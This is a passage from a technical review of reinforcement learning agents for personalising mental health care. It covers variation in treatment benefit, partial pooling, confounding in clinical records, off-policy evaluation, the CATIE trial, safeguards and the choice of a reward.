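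A more accurate forecast would still not tell a clinician which drug to choose. Among patients with four-week results in the placebo-controlled trials that Hieronymus and colleagues used, 36.4% of those on antipsychotics were in remission, compared with 31.1% of those on placebo. If the two groups were comparable and the drugs did not prevent anyone's remission, about 85% of the patients who remitted on a drug would have done so without it. A model that perfectly predicted who would remit on a drug would therefore mostly identify people who would have remitted anyway.

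### Whether the benefit itself differs

A researcher can't tell whether a drug helped a particular patient without knowing how that patient would have fared without it. Norbury and Seymour point out that developers usually train prediction models on treated patients alone and label those who improved as "responders". This label mixes the drug's effect with natural recovery, measurement error and regression to the mean. Repeated crossover trials address this problem by giving each patient both the drug and the placebo more than once, but they are rare because they are long and expensive and may be unethical. They also require the effects of one treatment to wear off before the next begins, which is unlikely for psychotherapy.

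Ordinary trials offer indirect evidence about whether patients respond differently to a drug. If a drug improved every patient's score by the same two points, the spread of scores would not change. If it helped some people greatly and others not at all, scores would usually be more spread out in the drug group than in the placebo group. Researchers therefore compare the standard deviations of the two groups, and a ratio of 1 is consistent with a constant benefit.

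Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, combined 222 trials of 61,144 adults in total. The ratio was 0.98 for final scores (95% interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes in score (0.99 to 1.02). Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, found almost the same result in 169 trials from the same database. Munkholm and colleagues conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume the average effect applies to each patient.

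Another group used the same database and reached the opposite conclusion by dividing each standard deviation by the average improvement. Volkmann and colleagues explain that this calculation assumes the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average. In the antidepressant trials, when the average improvement was 10% larger, the standard deviation was only about 1% larger, so the calculation made the drug group look less variable than it was.

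There is a better objection to the conclusion of a constant benefit. Let $v$ be the ratio of the standard deviations, $s_0$ the standard deviation of patients' improvement on placebo, $t$ the standard deviation of the drug's true benefit across patients, and $\rho$ the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and their benefit from the drug. A formula that Volkmann and colleagues use simplifies to

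$$v^2=1+\frac{t^2}{s_0^2}+2\rho\,\frac{t}{s_0}.$$

If $\rho$ is negative, the last term can cancel the one before it, so the ratio can be 1 even though benefits vary. A negative correlation is plausible because a drug can do little more for people who would recover on placebo.

In the antidepressant trials, $s_0$ is about 7.7 points on the Hamilton depression scale and the average benefit is about 2. If the true ratio were 1.02, the top of the range that Munkholm and colleagues and Volkmann and colleagues report for changes in score, $t$ would be about 1.5 points with no correlation. If benefits followed a bell curve, about a quarter of patients would gain more than 3 points and about one in eleven would do worse on the drug. With the same ratio and a correlation of −0.2, $t$ could be as high as 3.7 points. Volkmann and colleagues found by simulation that a standard deviation of 6.5 points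 would fit the trials only if the correlation were strong. They consider large differences in benefit unlikely, but their results do not rule out moderate ones.

*Understanding variability* describes two analyses of the same 17,202 patients by McCutcheon and colleagues. They first reported that improvement varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo, then reported that it varied more. The conclusion changed because they had first assumed a positive correlation between placebo and treatment effects, but later found a negative one using data from individual patients and whole studies.

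An agent that chooses between drugs also needs more information than these placebo comparisons provide. The benefits of two drugs over placebo may vary widely from patient to patient even if the same drug is better for everyone. Studies that compare drugs directly are closer to the agent's problem, but there are fewer of them. *Heterogeneity and efficacy of antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia* compares clozapine with other antipsychotics. In 11 studies of patients whose illness was not strictly treatment-resistant, the ratio was 0.98. In four studies of treatment-resistant patients, it was 1.84, but the 95% interval of 0.85 to 4.02 is too wide to support a conclusion.

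The trial results are therefore consistent with some variation in benefit, but they don't show who benefits most. To personalise drug treatment, a developer has to find something that predicts how much better one drug will work than another for a given patient, then confirm it in new patients. According to Munkholm and colleagues, decades of antidepressant research have produced no such predictor that clinicians use to select treatment.

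Text messages are easier to study because a micro-randomised trial works much like a repeated crossover trial if each message's effects fade quickly. Noise is then the main obstacle to measuring how much each patient benefits.

### One model, many models or a mixture

A single model fitted to everybody's data gives the same advice to any two people with the same recorded circumstances. Fitting a separate model to each person's data, as StayWell does, allows for every individual difference but leaves little data for each estimate.

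Partial pooling combines the two. Suppose an agent wants to know how one person's mood responds to an exercise tip, relative to that person's usual level. It takes a weighted average of the response seen in that person and the average response of everyone. The weight on the person's own data is

$$w=\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2/n}.$$

Here $t$ is the standard deviation of people's true responses to the tip, $s$ is the standard deviation of one person's ratings from day to day (written $\sigma$ in the earlier calculations), and $n$ is the number of times the person has received the tip and then rated their mood. The own-data weight rises when people's true responses differ more, when ratings are less noisy, or when there are more ratings.

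Suppose $t=0.2s$, which is generous because it is about five times the largest average effect in StayWell's random arm. With seven options over 60 days, $n$ is 8.6 and the weight on the person's own data is 0.26. If a person's ratings after exercise tips average 0.8 points above their usual level and the figure for everyone is 0.05, the pooled estimate is about 0.24 points. The person's own data would count as much as everyone else's only after 25 trials of each tip, which would take 175 days.

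The next table shows the typical error of each approach as a fraction of $s$, assuming $t=0.2s$ and the agent knows the average response exactly.

| Trials of the tip | Weight on own data | One model for all | One model per person | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 8.6 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

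After 8.6 trials, a separate model for each patient is much less accurate than one model for all patients. Partial pooling is the most accurate throughout, but in a 60-day programme it is only slightly more accurate than the single model.

More accurate estimates don't always lead to different choices. If seven options are equally good on average and a person has tried each equally often, partial pooling shrinks all seven estimates by the same proportion and leaves the same one on top. That option will appear $0.53s$ better than average in the person's own data, when its true advantage is about $0.14s$, and pooling corrects this overestimate. Pooling does change the choice when some options are better on average or the person has tried some more often than others. It also lets the agent start new users on whatever has worked for other people, instead of random messages.

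### Agents that learn across people

Bandits that pool in this way are called mixed-effects bandits. Their models have fixed effects, which everyone shares, and random effects, which describe how each person departs from the average. A recent example, reBandit, is designed to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. It starts from estimates based on earlier data and, as new results arrive, updates its estimate of how much people differ. This changes the weight it gives to each person's own data.

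reBandit's developers tested it in simulations built from data from a previous study. It did as well as the usual algorithms for phone-based programmes or better, and its lead grew as they made the simulated people differ more. That is what the formula for $w$ would predict, but the simulations can't establish how much real users differ or whether they would use less cannabis. The developers later deployed reBandit in MiWaves, a pilot study with real users.

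*BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that most bandits in health apps assume each recorded fact raises or lowers the expected reward along a straight line. But a message might help only in the evening, and only people who haven't opened the app for three days. BFTS can capture such combinations because it adds up the predictions of 100 small decision trees for each action. It also estimates how uncertain the total is by generating many versions of the trees that fit the data. To choose an action, it picks one version at random and takes the action that version predicts will work best. This method, called Thompson sampling, explores more when the versions' predictions differ more.

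Deng and colleagues tested BFTS on data from a trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. The trial randomised messages to 349 people for 30 days, giving up to 10,470 daily decisions. BFTS did not send any of these messages, so Deng and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate its performance. They report that engagement would have been over 30% higher than under the trial's policy.

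The trial chose actions at random, so an agent could beat its policy without any personalisation. Suppose people open an app on 10% of days with a message and 4% of days without, and a trial sends messages on 60% of days. They will open it on 7.6% of days overall. Sending everyone a message every day would raise this to 10%, a relative improvement of 32%. To find out how much personalisation adds, researchers should compare BFTS with the best single rule for everyone.

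The mathematical guarantee for BFTS also assumes that the circumstances at each decision are independent of those at earlier decisions. This assumption can fail in a health app, where the same person returns the next day, often in a similar mood.

### When the person changes

The formula for $w$ assumes that a person's response to a message stays the same, but it may change over two months. Norbury and Seymour cite a median length of about 20 weeks for a depressive episode, so if someone recovers during a programme, the agent's data may mostly show how they responded when depressed. Gazi and colleagues add that people's needs, preferences and availability can change between deployments, so data from an earlier programme may not suit a later one.

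How much an agent should forget depends on why the person changed. In a relapse, the person returns to an earlier state, and data from the earlier episode may become useful again. The agent should keep that data and label it with how severe the symptoms were at the time. Dividing the data by severity leaves fewer observations for each state, and it works only if the agent can tell which state the person is in.

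A life event can suddenly make old data misleading. Suppose exercise tips raise someone's mood by 0.4 points for 30 days, then lower it by 0.2 after a back injury. On day 60 the average effect over the whole period is still +0.1, so an agent that weights all the data equally may keep sending the tips. An agent that discards the first 30 days has only about four trials left. If the person's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which is larger than the change the agent needs to detect. It would be far quicker to ask the person whether anything important has happened.

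Learning is harder to recognise. Someone who has learned to take a walk when they feel low no longer needs a tip suggesting it, so the tip's measured effect falls towards zero. The ratings would look much the same if the person had become habituated to the tip and stopped reading it. The agent should send the tip less often in both cases, but only the first is a success.

For gradual change, there is a simple formula for how much to remember. Suppose the person's true response drifts at random, with a standard deviation of $q$ between one trial of a tip and the next. If the agent averages the last $n$ trials, its squared error is about

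$$\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{q^2n}{3}.$$

The error in the agent's estimate of a person's response to a tip has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as the agent uses more data. The other comes from old data being out of date and grows as the agent uses more of it. The total error is smallest when the agent uses the last $n=\sqrt{3}\,s/q$ trials of the tip, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one trial and $q$ is the standard deviation of the drift between trials. If the response drifts by $0.03s$ a day and the agent tries each of seven tips once a week, it should use about 22 trials of each tip, or five months of data. A 60-day programme provides fewer than nine, so the agent should keep them all. The person's response will typically have moved by $0.23s$ by the end, but discarding data would still add more error than it removed.

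### Checking whether personalisation is real

After a programme, developers may notice that the agent sent one person mostly exercise tips and another mostly tips on helpful thinking. This difference alone doesn't show that the agent personalised its choices, because an agent that learns from noise would also send some tips more than others, and which ones would differ from person to person.

Resampling can check for this. The developers choose a measure of personalisation, such as the number of people for whom one tip made up more than half of the messages in the final two weeks. They then use the trial's data to build a simulation in which each person keeps their usual mood, daily ups and downs and pattern of missed replies, but every tip has the same effect on everyone. They run the whole agent in this simulation several hundred times and count the apparent favourites in each run.

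Suppose the agent found favourites for 40 of 100 people in the real trial. If the simulated runs average 35 and about one in six reaches 40 or more, the result could easily be chance. If no run goes above 30, chance is a poor explanation. The agent has to learn again from the start in every run, because each rating influenced the messages that followed and shuffling the finished records wouldn't reproduce that.

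The simulated noise also has to resemble the real noise. People's moods tend to stay low or high for several days, so an agent that happens to send the same tip throughout a good week may wrongly conclude that the tip suits that person especially well. If the simulation draws each day's mood independently, it will have fewer such weeks than real life and produce too few of these mistakes, making the real agent look more successful than it was.

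## Learning from past records or from experiments on patients

To personalise treatment, an agent has to predict how a patient would fare on treatments they haven't had. It can learn this from the records of other people who had those treatments, or by trying the treatments on patients. Records can mislead because clinicians chose the treatments in them for their own reasons. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, but that is hard to justify when a wrong choice could do serious harm.

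### Why a helpful treatment can look harmful

Confounding occurs when something influences both the treatment a patient receives and how they fare, which distorts the apparent relation between the two. For example, a clinician deciding whether to admit someone with suicidal thoughts to psychiatric care notices much that never reaches the record, such as a long pause before an answer or a remark from a worried sister. Clinicians admit the people they think are most at risk, and those people were more likely to attempt suicide anyway.

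Suppose 10,000 people come to emergency departments with suicidal thoughts, and clinicians correctly judge that 3,000 of them are at high risk. Admission lowers everyone's chance of a suicide attempt over the next six months by a third, from 30% to 20% in the high-risk group and from 6% to 4% in the rest. Clinicians admit 80% of the high-risk group and 10% of the rest.

| | Admitted | Attempts | Sent home | Attempts |
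|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,400 | 480 (20%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| Lower risk | 700 | 28 (4%) | 6,300 | 378 (6%) |
| Everyone | 3,100 | 508 (16.4%) | 6,900 | 558 (8.1%) |

Admission helps both groups, but an agent that lacks the clinicians' judgement can learn only from the bottom row, where admitted people attempt suicide twice as often as people sent home. It would learn to send everyone home and would predict about 810 attempts. There would actually be 1,320, compared with 1,066 under the clinicians' own decisions. Training on ten million records would make the agent more confident in its prediction but would not correct the mistake.

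A recorded risk score may not help much. Suppose a questionnaire flags 70% of the high-risk group and 20% of the others, and clinicians ignore it and use their own judgement. Among the flagged people, 18.8% of those admitted attempt suicide, compared with 12.0% of those sent home. Among the unflagged people, the figures are 13.0% and 6.8%, so admission still looks harmful in both groups.

Other gaps in the record cause similar problems. *The application of AI-driven digital phenotyping and interventions in neuropsychiatric disorders* notes that outcomes also depend on whether people take their medication, what other illnesses they have and what surroundings they live in. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* adds that a record may show only that a clinician ordered a treatment, not that the patient received it. Treating the recorded data as the "state" doesn't fix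 these gaps, because the Markov assumption then amounts to assuming that nothing important is missing.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has followed

The simplest form of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which looks through the old data for patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, and counts them more heavily if that treatment was an unusual choice for someone like them. Let $b(a\mid h)$ be the probability that the clinicians or the trial gave treatment $a$ to a patient with history $h$, and let $\pi(a\mid h)$ be the same probability under the new policy. Over $T$ stages, patient $i$ gets the weight

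$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{t}\mid h_{t})}{b(a_{t}\mid h_{t})},$$

and the estimate for the new policy is the average of $w_iY_i$ over all $n$ patients, where $Y_i$ is the outcome.

An analyst may want to estimate the rate of attempts if everyone were sent home. If the records omit the clinicians' judgement of risk, the best the analyst can do is give each person who went home a weight of 1/0.69, which gives an estimate of 8.1%. If the records include it, high-risk people who went home get a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1.11, which gives the correct estimate of 13.2%. The method works if the probabilities used to calculate the weights are right. In a randomised trial they are, because the researchers set them.

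Even in a trial, few patients may match the policy. Suppose a trial has three stages and assigns one of four treatments at each with equal probability. A policy that names one treatment for each history will match a patient's care at all three stages with probability $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64. Out of 1,000 patients, about 16 match, and the other 984 have a weight of zero. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

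is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. Here it is 16. If 40% of the matching patients are in remission, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 64%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 23,600 patients.

Trials in which people stop treatment once they recover do a little better. With remission rates of 35% at the first stage and 30% at the second, about 107 of the 1,000 patients match the policy for as long as their treatment lasts. But the seven of them who went through all three stages have a weight of 64 each, while the 88 who recovered at the first stage have a weight of 4 each, so the effective sample size is only about 30. One more recovery among the seven would raise the estimate by 6.4 percentage points.

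The problem is far worse with daily messages. With seven equally likely options each day, a given policy's choices match the messages received by only one person in 16,807 over five days. Evaluating a bandit avoids this by treating each day as a separate decision, so that a seventh of all days match, but this requires ignoring the effects of earlier messages.

Fitted Q-evaluation uses every patient, including those who don't match. It works backwards through the stages as Q-learning does, but at each stage it uses the predicted value of the treatment that the new policy would choose, instead of the highest predicted value:

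$$Q_1^{\pi}(h_1,a_1)=\mathbb{E}\left[Q_2^{\pi}\big(H_2,\pi(H_2)\big)\mid H_1=h_1,\ A_1=a_1\right].$$

The regression gives steadier estimates, but they depend on it being right about treatments that patients of a certain kind seldom received. Doubly robust methods combine the regression with importance weights, so that either can correct for an error in the other. None of these methods detects a hidden cause. If the clinicians' judgement were missing from the records, all three would put the rate of attempts at 8.1%. *The Evidence Ladder* therefore treats agreement between estimators as a useful check, but not as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share.

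Caution about unfamiliar treatments doesn't help here either. Some offline algorithms penalize treatments that are rare in the data, and others choose only among those that clinicians commonly gave to similar patients. This stops the agent from recommending a treatment because it happened to work in a few cases. But clinicians sent 69% of the emergency patients home, so the data would offer ample support for that option even under a very cautious algorithm.

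### The CATIE trial

Assigning each treatment at random removes confounding from the choice of treatment. STAR\*D did this in part, and CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), a schizophrenia trial, did it more fully. *A case study of SMART attributes* (Moodie, Karran and Shortreed, 2016) describes CATIE's design and compares it with 48 conventional trials.

The CATIE trial enrolled 1,460 people and followed them monthly for up to 18 months. It first randomised them to perphenazine, olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or ziprasidone. At any visit, a patient could decide with their clinician to stop the drug, and the trial then randomised them again, to clozapine or one of the original drugs other than perphenazine. It never reassigned the drug a patient had just stopped, and it didn't offer clozapine to anyone who had stopped because of side effects. Clozapine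 is highly effective, but it can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so patients need regular blood tests.

These restrictions don't bias the results, because the trial recorded each person's reason for stopping and an analyst can compare people who had the same options. But they limit what an agent can learn. Patients who stopped a drug because of side effects had no chance of being assigned clozapine, so the trial's data can't be weighted to evaluate a policy that would give it to them. CATIE also randomised the next drug but let patients and clinicians decide when to switch, so a comparison of early and late switching could be as confounded as one based on hospital records.

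Even in a trial of this size, the number of people per treatment sequence shrinks quickly. If the five starting drugs had been equally likely, about 292 people would have begun on each. If each group had then split evenly among four second drugs, about 73 people would have followed each sequence. Half of the participants left before the 18 months ended, although Moodie and colleagues found that CATIE kept more people at any given month than most conventional trials.

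In 2011, statisticians published a reinforcement learning analysis of data from the trial. They filled in the missing data with multiple imputation. Because patients' measurements varied so much, they estimated Q-values with one formula for all patients instead of storing a separate value for each possible state. They also estimated the uncertainty in the recommended policy's Q-values, so that a clinician could distinguish a firm recommendation from a near tie. The analysis concerned the policy's expected results, and no patient's treatment depended on it.

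People in CATIE also had milder symptoms on average than those in most of the conventional trials. Their average starting score on the PANSS, a scale of schizophrenia symptoms, was 75.7, whereas the middle half of the conventional trials had averages between 83.4 and 97.9. CATIE excluded people with severe treatment-resistant illness, and Moodie and colleagues list suicide risk among the most common reasons for exclusion from the conventional trials. The best data on treatment sequences therefore tend to lack the patients for whom a bad sequence would be most dangerous.

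### When an apparent gain is only confounding

Researchers have used machine learning to derive treatment rules elsewhere in psychiatry. Wu, Luedtke and colleagues (2020) derived one for first-episode schizophrenia in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Individualized Treatment Rule*. In opioid use disorder, researchers learned a rule for when to raise the dose of buprenorphine-naloxone, and in their analysis it outperformed a clinician-defined strategy.

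Developers usually test such rules on patients whose data they didn't use to build them. This guards against fitting noise but not against confounding. If the data come from ordinary care, the same clinicians chose these patients' treatments for the same unrecorded reasons. For example, if an analyst randomly split the 10,000 emergency patients into two halves, admission would appear to double the risk in both.

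*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examines this problem in detail in stroke care. Rhee trained agents on the records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. At two points in each patient's care, the agents chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin. The main reward was based on the patient's disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6, with each point worth 0.167 units of reward.

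The learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the physicians under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This larger advantage is only about 6% of a point on the disability scale, but a reader could easily take it for solid evidence of improvement.

Rhee then trained a separate model to forecast each patient's disability from facts recorded before treatment. The new reward was the difference between the patient's actual outcome and this forecast, and Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

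Subtracting a forecast shouldn't change the result of a sound comparison. If $X$ is what was known before treatment and $f(X)$ is the forecast, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{new}}-f(X)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{old}}-f(X)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{new}}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{old}}\right],$$

because both policies treat the same patients and the forecast cancels out. A gain that shrinks after the subtraction suggests that the first evaluation had credited the policy with differences in how ill people were to begin with. The case isn't watertight. The agent learned a new policy for each reward, so part of the change may reflect a different policy, and Rhee estimates that the subtraction could have removed up to 27% of any real benefit.

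The larger gain had passed a standard check for confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's E-value was 18, which would normally be reassuring, but the problem here was severity that the hospitals had recorded, which the E-value doesn't address. Rhee's remedy, a forecast, can remove only what its inputs capture. It would do little for the emergency patients, because nobody wrote down what the clinicians noticed.

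Two other results from the registry matter for psychiatry. The effective sample size for importance weighting was 0.21%, so the 44,894 patients provided about as much information as 94 would have. Rhee's estimates of the policy's advantage were also 5 to 131 times larger when taken directly from the agent's own Q-values than when made by fitted Q-evaluation. The paper is a preprint by a single author at an AI company, and it covers one country's specialist hospitals, where care already followed guidelines closely and left little to improve. Still, stroke teams measure severity with a standard neurological examination, and psychiatric records rarely contain anything so consistent. A similar analysis of psychiatric records would probably have more confounding and less chance of detecting it.

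### Simulated patients

A simulator lets an agent try any action without harming anyone. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends building one from the data of earlier programmes and making many versions of it. In one version the messages might have weak effects, in another people might differ more from one another, and in a third their replies might arrive late or not at all. The designers then pick the algorithm that performs best across all the versions they consider plausible.

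Simulation is a good way to choose between algorithms, but it can't replace finding out what treatments do. A simulator fitted to the emergency records would produce patients whose risk of attempting suicide was 8% at home and 16% after admission. An agent trained on a billion of these patients would estimate those risks very precisely and learn to send everyone home. Varying the simulator would help only if one version assumed that admission lowers the risk, and the designers would need a reason from outside the data to believe that version.

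A simulator built on a randomised trial is more reliable for the treatments in that trial. Its predictions about everything else are still guesses, including those about treatment sequences that the trial never used and people who were excluded from it.

### When it is acceptable to experiment

Some of what an agent learns by exploring may benefit the same person later, but much of it benefits other people.

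Medical ethics usually starts by requiring that informed clinicians be genuinely unsure which option is better. For an agent, this has to be true of the particular patient, because two antidepressants may be equally good on average while one is plainly wrong for someone who reacted badly to it last year. The uncertainty also has to last. Each result reduces it, so an experiment that was fair in the first week may be unfair by the eighth. A rule that keeps assigning every option for the whole trial will continue to give some people a treatment that the evidence suggests is worse.

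How much this matters depends on what can go wrong. Suppose an agent spends a tenth of a 60-day programme sending a tip that is 0.3 mood points worse than the alternative. The person loses 1.8 points in total, or an average of 0.03 a day. Now suppose an agent gives a tenth of 1,000 patients a drug that causes serious reactions in 2 more people in every 100 than the alternative. About two patients will have a serious reaction they would otherwise have avoided. *The Evidence Ladder* similarly distinguishes between an inexpensive message, which can support cautious learning on live users, and a drug or device, which may need evidence beforehand and close oversight. But messages aren't always safe, since a cheerful suggestion to exercise may do serious harm to someone who is planning to kill themselves that night.

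Consent is harder to obtain for a learning agent than for a fixed treatment. People need to understand that a program picks their messages partly at random and that their replies change what it sends. The policy that will choose their messages on day 60 doesn't exist when they sign the consent form, so nobody can describe it to them. Researchers can only explain the options the program may choose from, the limits on it and who can switch it off.

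Mental illness also raises the question of capacity, the ability to understand a decision, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Many people with severe mental illness have capacity, but it can come and go. Someone may join a programme while well, then have a manic or psychotic episode three months later and be unable to understand what they agreed to. An agent that experiments every day would still be relying on their original consent. A designer could ask for consent again at intervals, or let people decide in advance which warning signs should end the experiment and return them to ordinary care. These safeguards would protect people, but they would also end data collection just as people became most ill, so the agent would have the least data on the periods when good decisions matter most.

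### Safeguards and their gaps

Designers can limit the agent to a set of approved actions, much as CATIE ruled out clozapine after side effects. *The Evidence Ladder* advises against relying on a large reward penalty instead, because the agent can weigh the penalty against gains. If harm from a dangerous drug combination carries a penalty of 1,000 points and the agent estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 0.1 points, and an expected benefit of 0.2 points outweighs it. If a filter removes the combination, the agent can't choose it, whatever the expected benefit. In Rhee's study, 6% of the agent's choices would have broken clinical guidelines, and a filter caught all of them.

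However, a filter checks one action at a time, so it will pass 20 messages in a single week if each is acceptable on its own. It will also pass a generally sensible exercise tip for someone who hurt their back yesterday. The filter depends on the patient's record too, so a rule against a certain drug in pregnancy fails if nobody has entered the pregnancy.

Clinicians can approve each decision when there are only a few, as with drugs, but not when an agent sends thousands of messages a day. People who review many computer recommendations also tend to trust them too readily or tire of the alerts, so they may end up approving them without much thought. When clinicians do overrule the agent, they can reintroduce confounding. Suppose an agent randomises patients between drugs A and B, and clinicians move the patients who worry them most from A to B. Drug B will then appear worse than it is, for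 the same reason that admission appeared harmful. Researchers can avoid this by comparing patients according to the drug the agent recommended, regardless of which one they took, but this measures the combined effect of the agent and the clinicians. The agent can also defer to a clinician only when its own estimates are too uncertain, which leaves clinicians more time for the cases that need them.

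A stopping rule ends a trial if too many people come to harm. It works best when the harm is common and appears quickly. Suppose a policy doubles the rate of serious deterioration from 2% to 4% in a trial with 300 people in each arm. The final comparison would have only about a 30% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance threshold, and an interim check would have a smaller chance. Harm is even harder to detect if the agent keeps learning during the trial, because the harm recorded in the first month came from a policy that may no longer be in use by the third.

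Software faults need separate monitoring. StayWell's two coding errors are examples, and Ghosh and colleagues describe others from trials they worked on. In the pilot of MiWaves, the cannabis programme that uses reBandit, the agent shared a computer with the rest of the system, and both crashed when memory ran short. A separate bug gave the agent the wrong time of day at each decision. The team fixed the bug during the study and recorded which version made each later decision. In HeartSteps, step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the agent used estimates instead. The system later overwrote the estimates with the true counts, so nobody can now recover the data behind those decisions.

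*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends planning a fallback for such failures before the trial begins. Trella and colleagues explain that in Oralytics, a phone that couldn't fetch its latest schedule of prompts kept using the previous one. If the system couldn't build a schedule at all, it chose at random, with even odds, whether to send each prompt. Choosing at random is harmless for toothbrushing, but an agent managing antidepressants would have to fall back on ordinary care, with a clinician who knew that the agent had failed.

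Crashes are easy to detect because they leave obvious traces. Monitoring is less useful for errors like the MiWaves timing bug, which produced decisions that could pass for normal ones. It is even less useful when an agent runs exactly as its designers intended but has the wrong reward.

*Monitoring Fidelity* also recommends keeping the probability of each action within preset limits, which protects the data rather than the participants. If the agent never lets an action's probability fall below 0.1, no single decision can have a weight above 10 when researchers later use the data to evaluate another policy that always takes one action. At a probability of 0.001, the weight could reach 1,000, and one person's response on a single afternoon might determine the result. Learning from the records later therefore requires some continued experimentation now, and participants should know that they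 bear the burden of it.

### How far the evidence has come

*The Evidence Ladder*, a narrative review from September 2026, sets out six rungs between an idea for a policy and a trustworthy treatment. The review covers healthcare in general and doesn't rate mental health projects. The work described so far fits on its rungs roughly as follows.

| Rung | Question | Mental health work |
|---|---|---|
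| Formulation | Do the state, actions and reward fit the clinical decision? | Explicit in texting programmes, but nobody has shown that better mood ratings lead to recovery |
| Identification | Can the data support the comparison? | Yes for choices that STAR\*D and CATIE randomised; doubtful for ordinary records |
| Estimation | Does the policy look better, and how certain is that? | Q-learning on STAR\*D, CATIE and a bipolar trial |
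| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Imputing STAR\*D's missing data overturned a recommendation |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when people use it? | StayWell found no clear benefit; MiWaves was a pilot |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep working after launch? | No evidence from these projects, which ended with their trials |

Drug policies draw on good randomised data, but their effects have only been estimated. Messaging agents were tested in live trials quickly, because a poor message seldom does lasting harm, but the earlier question about their reward remains unanswered. The review says that reaching a higher rung doesn't make up for missing a lower one. It also recommends that researchers report the highest rung they have reached, which could mislead readers who take it as a grade, since StayWell would score five out of six even though its agent may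 have done nothing for depression.

For drug policies, the next step could be a silent trial, in which the agent makes recommendations that nobody sees or acts on. This would show how often the agent disagrees with clinicians and whether it favours treatments with little evidence behind them, but only a randomised comparison could show who is right. In the earlier example, starting with drug B and choosing the follow-up well led to remission in 51% of patients, compared with 44.75% for drug A. A trial would need about 1,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, before allowing for dropouts. The total of about 2,000 patients is roughly half the number who enrolled in STAR\*D, and the trial would test only one policy against one alternative.

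## Choosing which outcome to reward

An agent needs an outcome to use as its reward, just as a trial of two drug policies needs one to judge them by. Remission is only one candidate. Precise measurement can't make up for a bad choice, because if the outcome is the wrong one, reducing noise with more data makes the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose message A helps people recover more than message B, and a designer is choosing between two rewards: a recovery questionnaire and a score for time spent in the app. On the questionnaire, A's average is 0.2 points higher, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. On the app-time score, B's average is 0.2 points higher, and the standard deviation is 0.5 points. The table shows the chance that an agent ranks message A first.

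| Trials of each message | Recovery questionnaire | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 26% |
| 50 | 69% | 2% |
| 800 | 98% | Almost 0% |

Time in the app is a proxy reward, a measurable signal that an agent optimises in place of the outcome people want. Every reward in these programmes is a proxy to some extent, because nobody can observe recovery from day to day. A proxy is good enough if it ranks the options in the same order as the real outcome would. Before collecting data, designers can look for cases where the reward would be high even though care is failing, or low even though care is working.

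| Reward | High although care is failing | Low although care is working |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom score | Symptoms ease on a drug with side effects that the questionnaire doesn't cover | Someone returns to work with the same symptoms |
| Remission cut-off | A score slips from just above the line to just below it | A very ill person's score halves but stays above the line |
| Daily mood | Someone avoids everything they fear | Someone is in the first weeks of exposure therapy |
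| App use | Someone scrolls through the app at 3 am because they can't sleep | Someone recovers and stops opening the app |
| Attendance | Sessions are pleasant but change nothing | Someone gets well and finishes early |
| Therapist-patient alliance | The therapist never challenges the patient | The two disagree over a hard but useful exercise |

A cut-off also affects whom an agent helps. Suppose a phone call from a counsellor lowers anyone's PHQ-9 score by 4 points, and remission means a score below 5. A call takes one person from 8 to 4 and another from 20 to 16. An agent rewarded for remissions earns a reward only for the first call, so it would send every call to people who are already nearly well.

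Exposure therapy treats a fear by having the person face what they avoid, in planned, repeated steps. Someone who panics in crowds might begin by standing at the entrance to a supermarket. This often raises distress before the fear subsides. If the exercises lower a person's daily mood by 1 point for 14 days, then raise it by 0.5 points for the remaining 46 days of a programme, the total gain is 9 points. But a contextual bandit counts only the immediate loss, and an agent that plans ten days ahead counts a loss of 10 points. An agent would need a longer horizon to learn to suggest the exercises.

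A longer horizon doesn't help with avoidance. Someone who stays at home to escape crowds may honestly rate every day a 7 for years, but those ratings don't reflect the job or friendships they have given up. If the agent were rewarded for completed exercises instead, it could set exercises that are too easy to help, or press someone to continue when they should stop.

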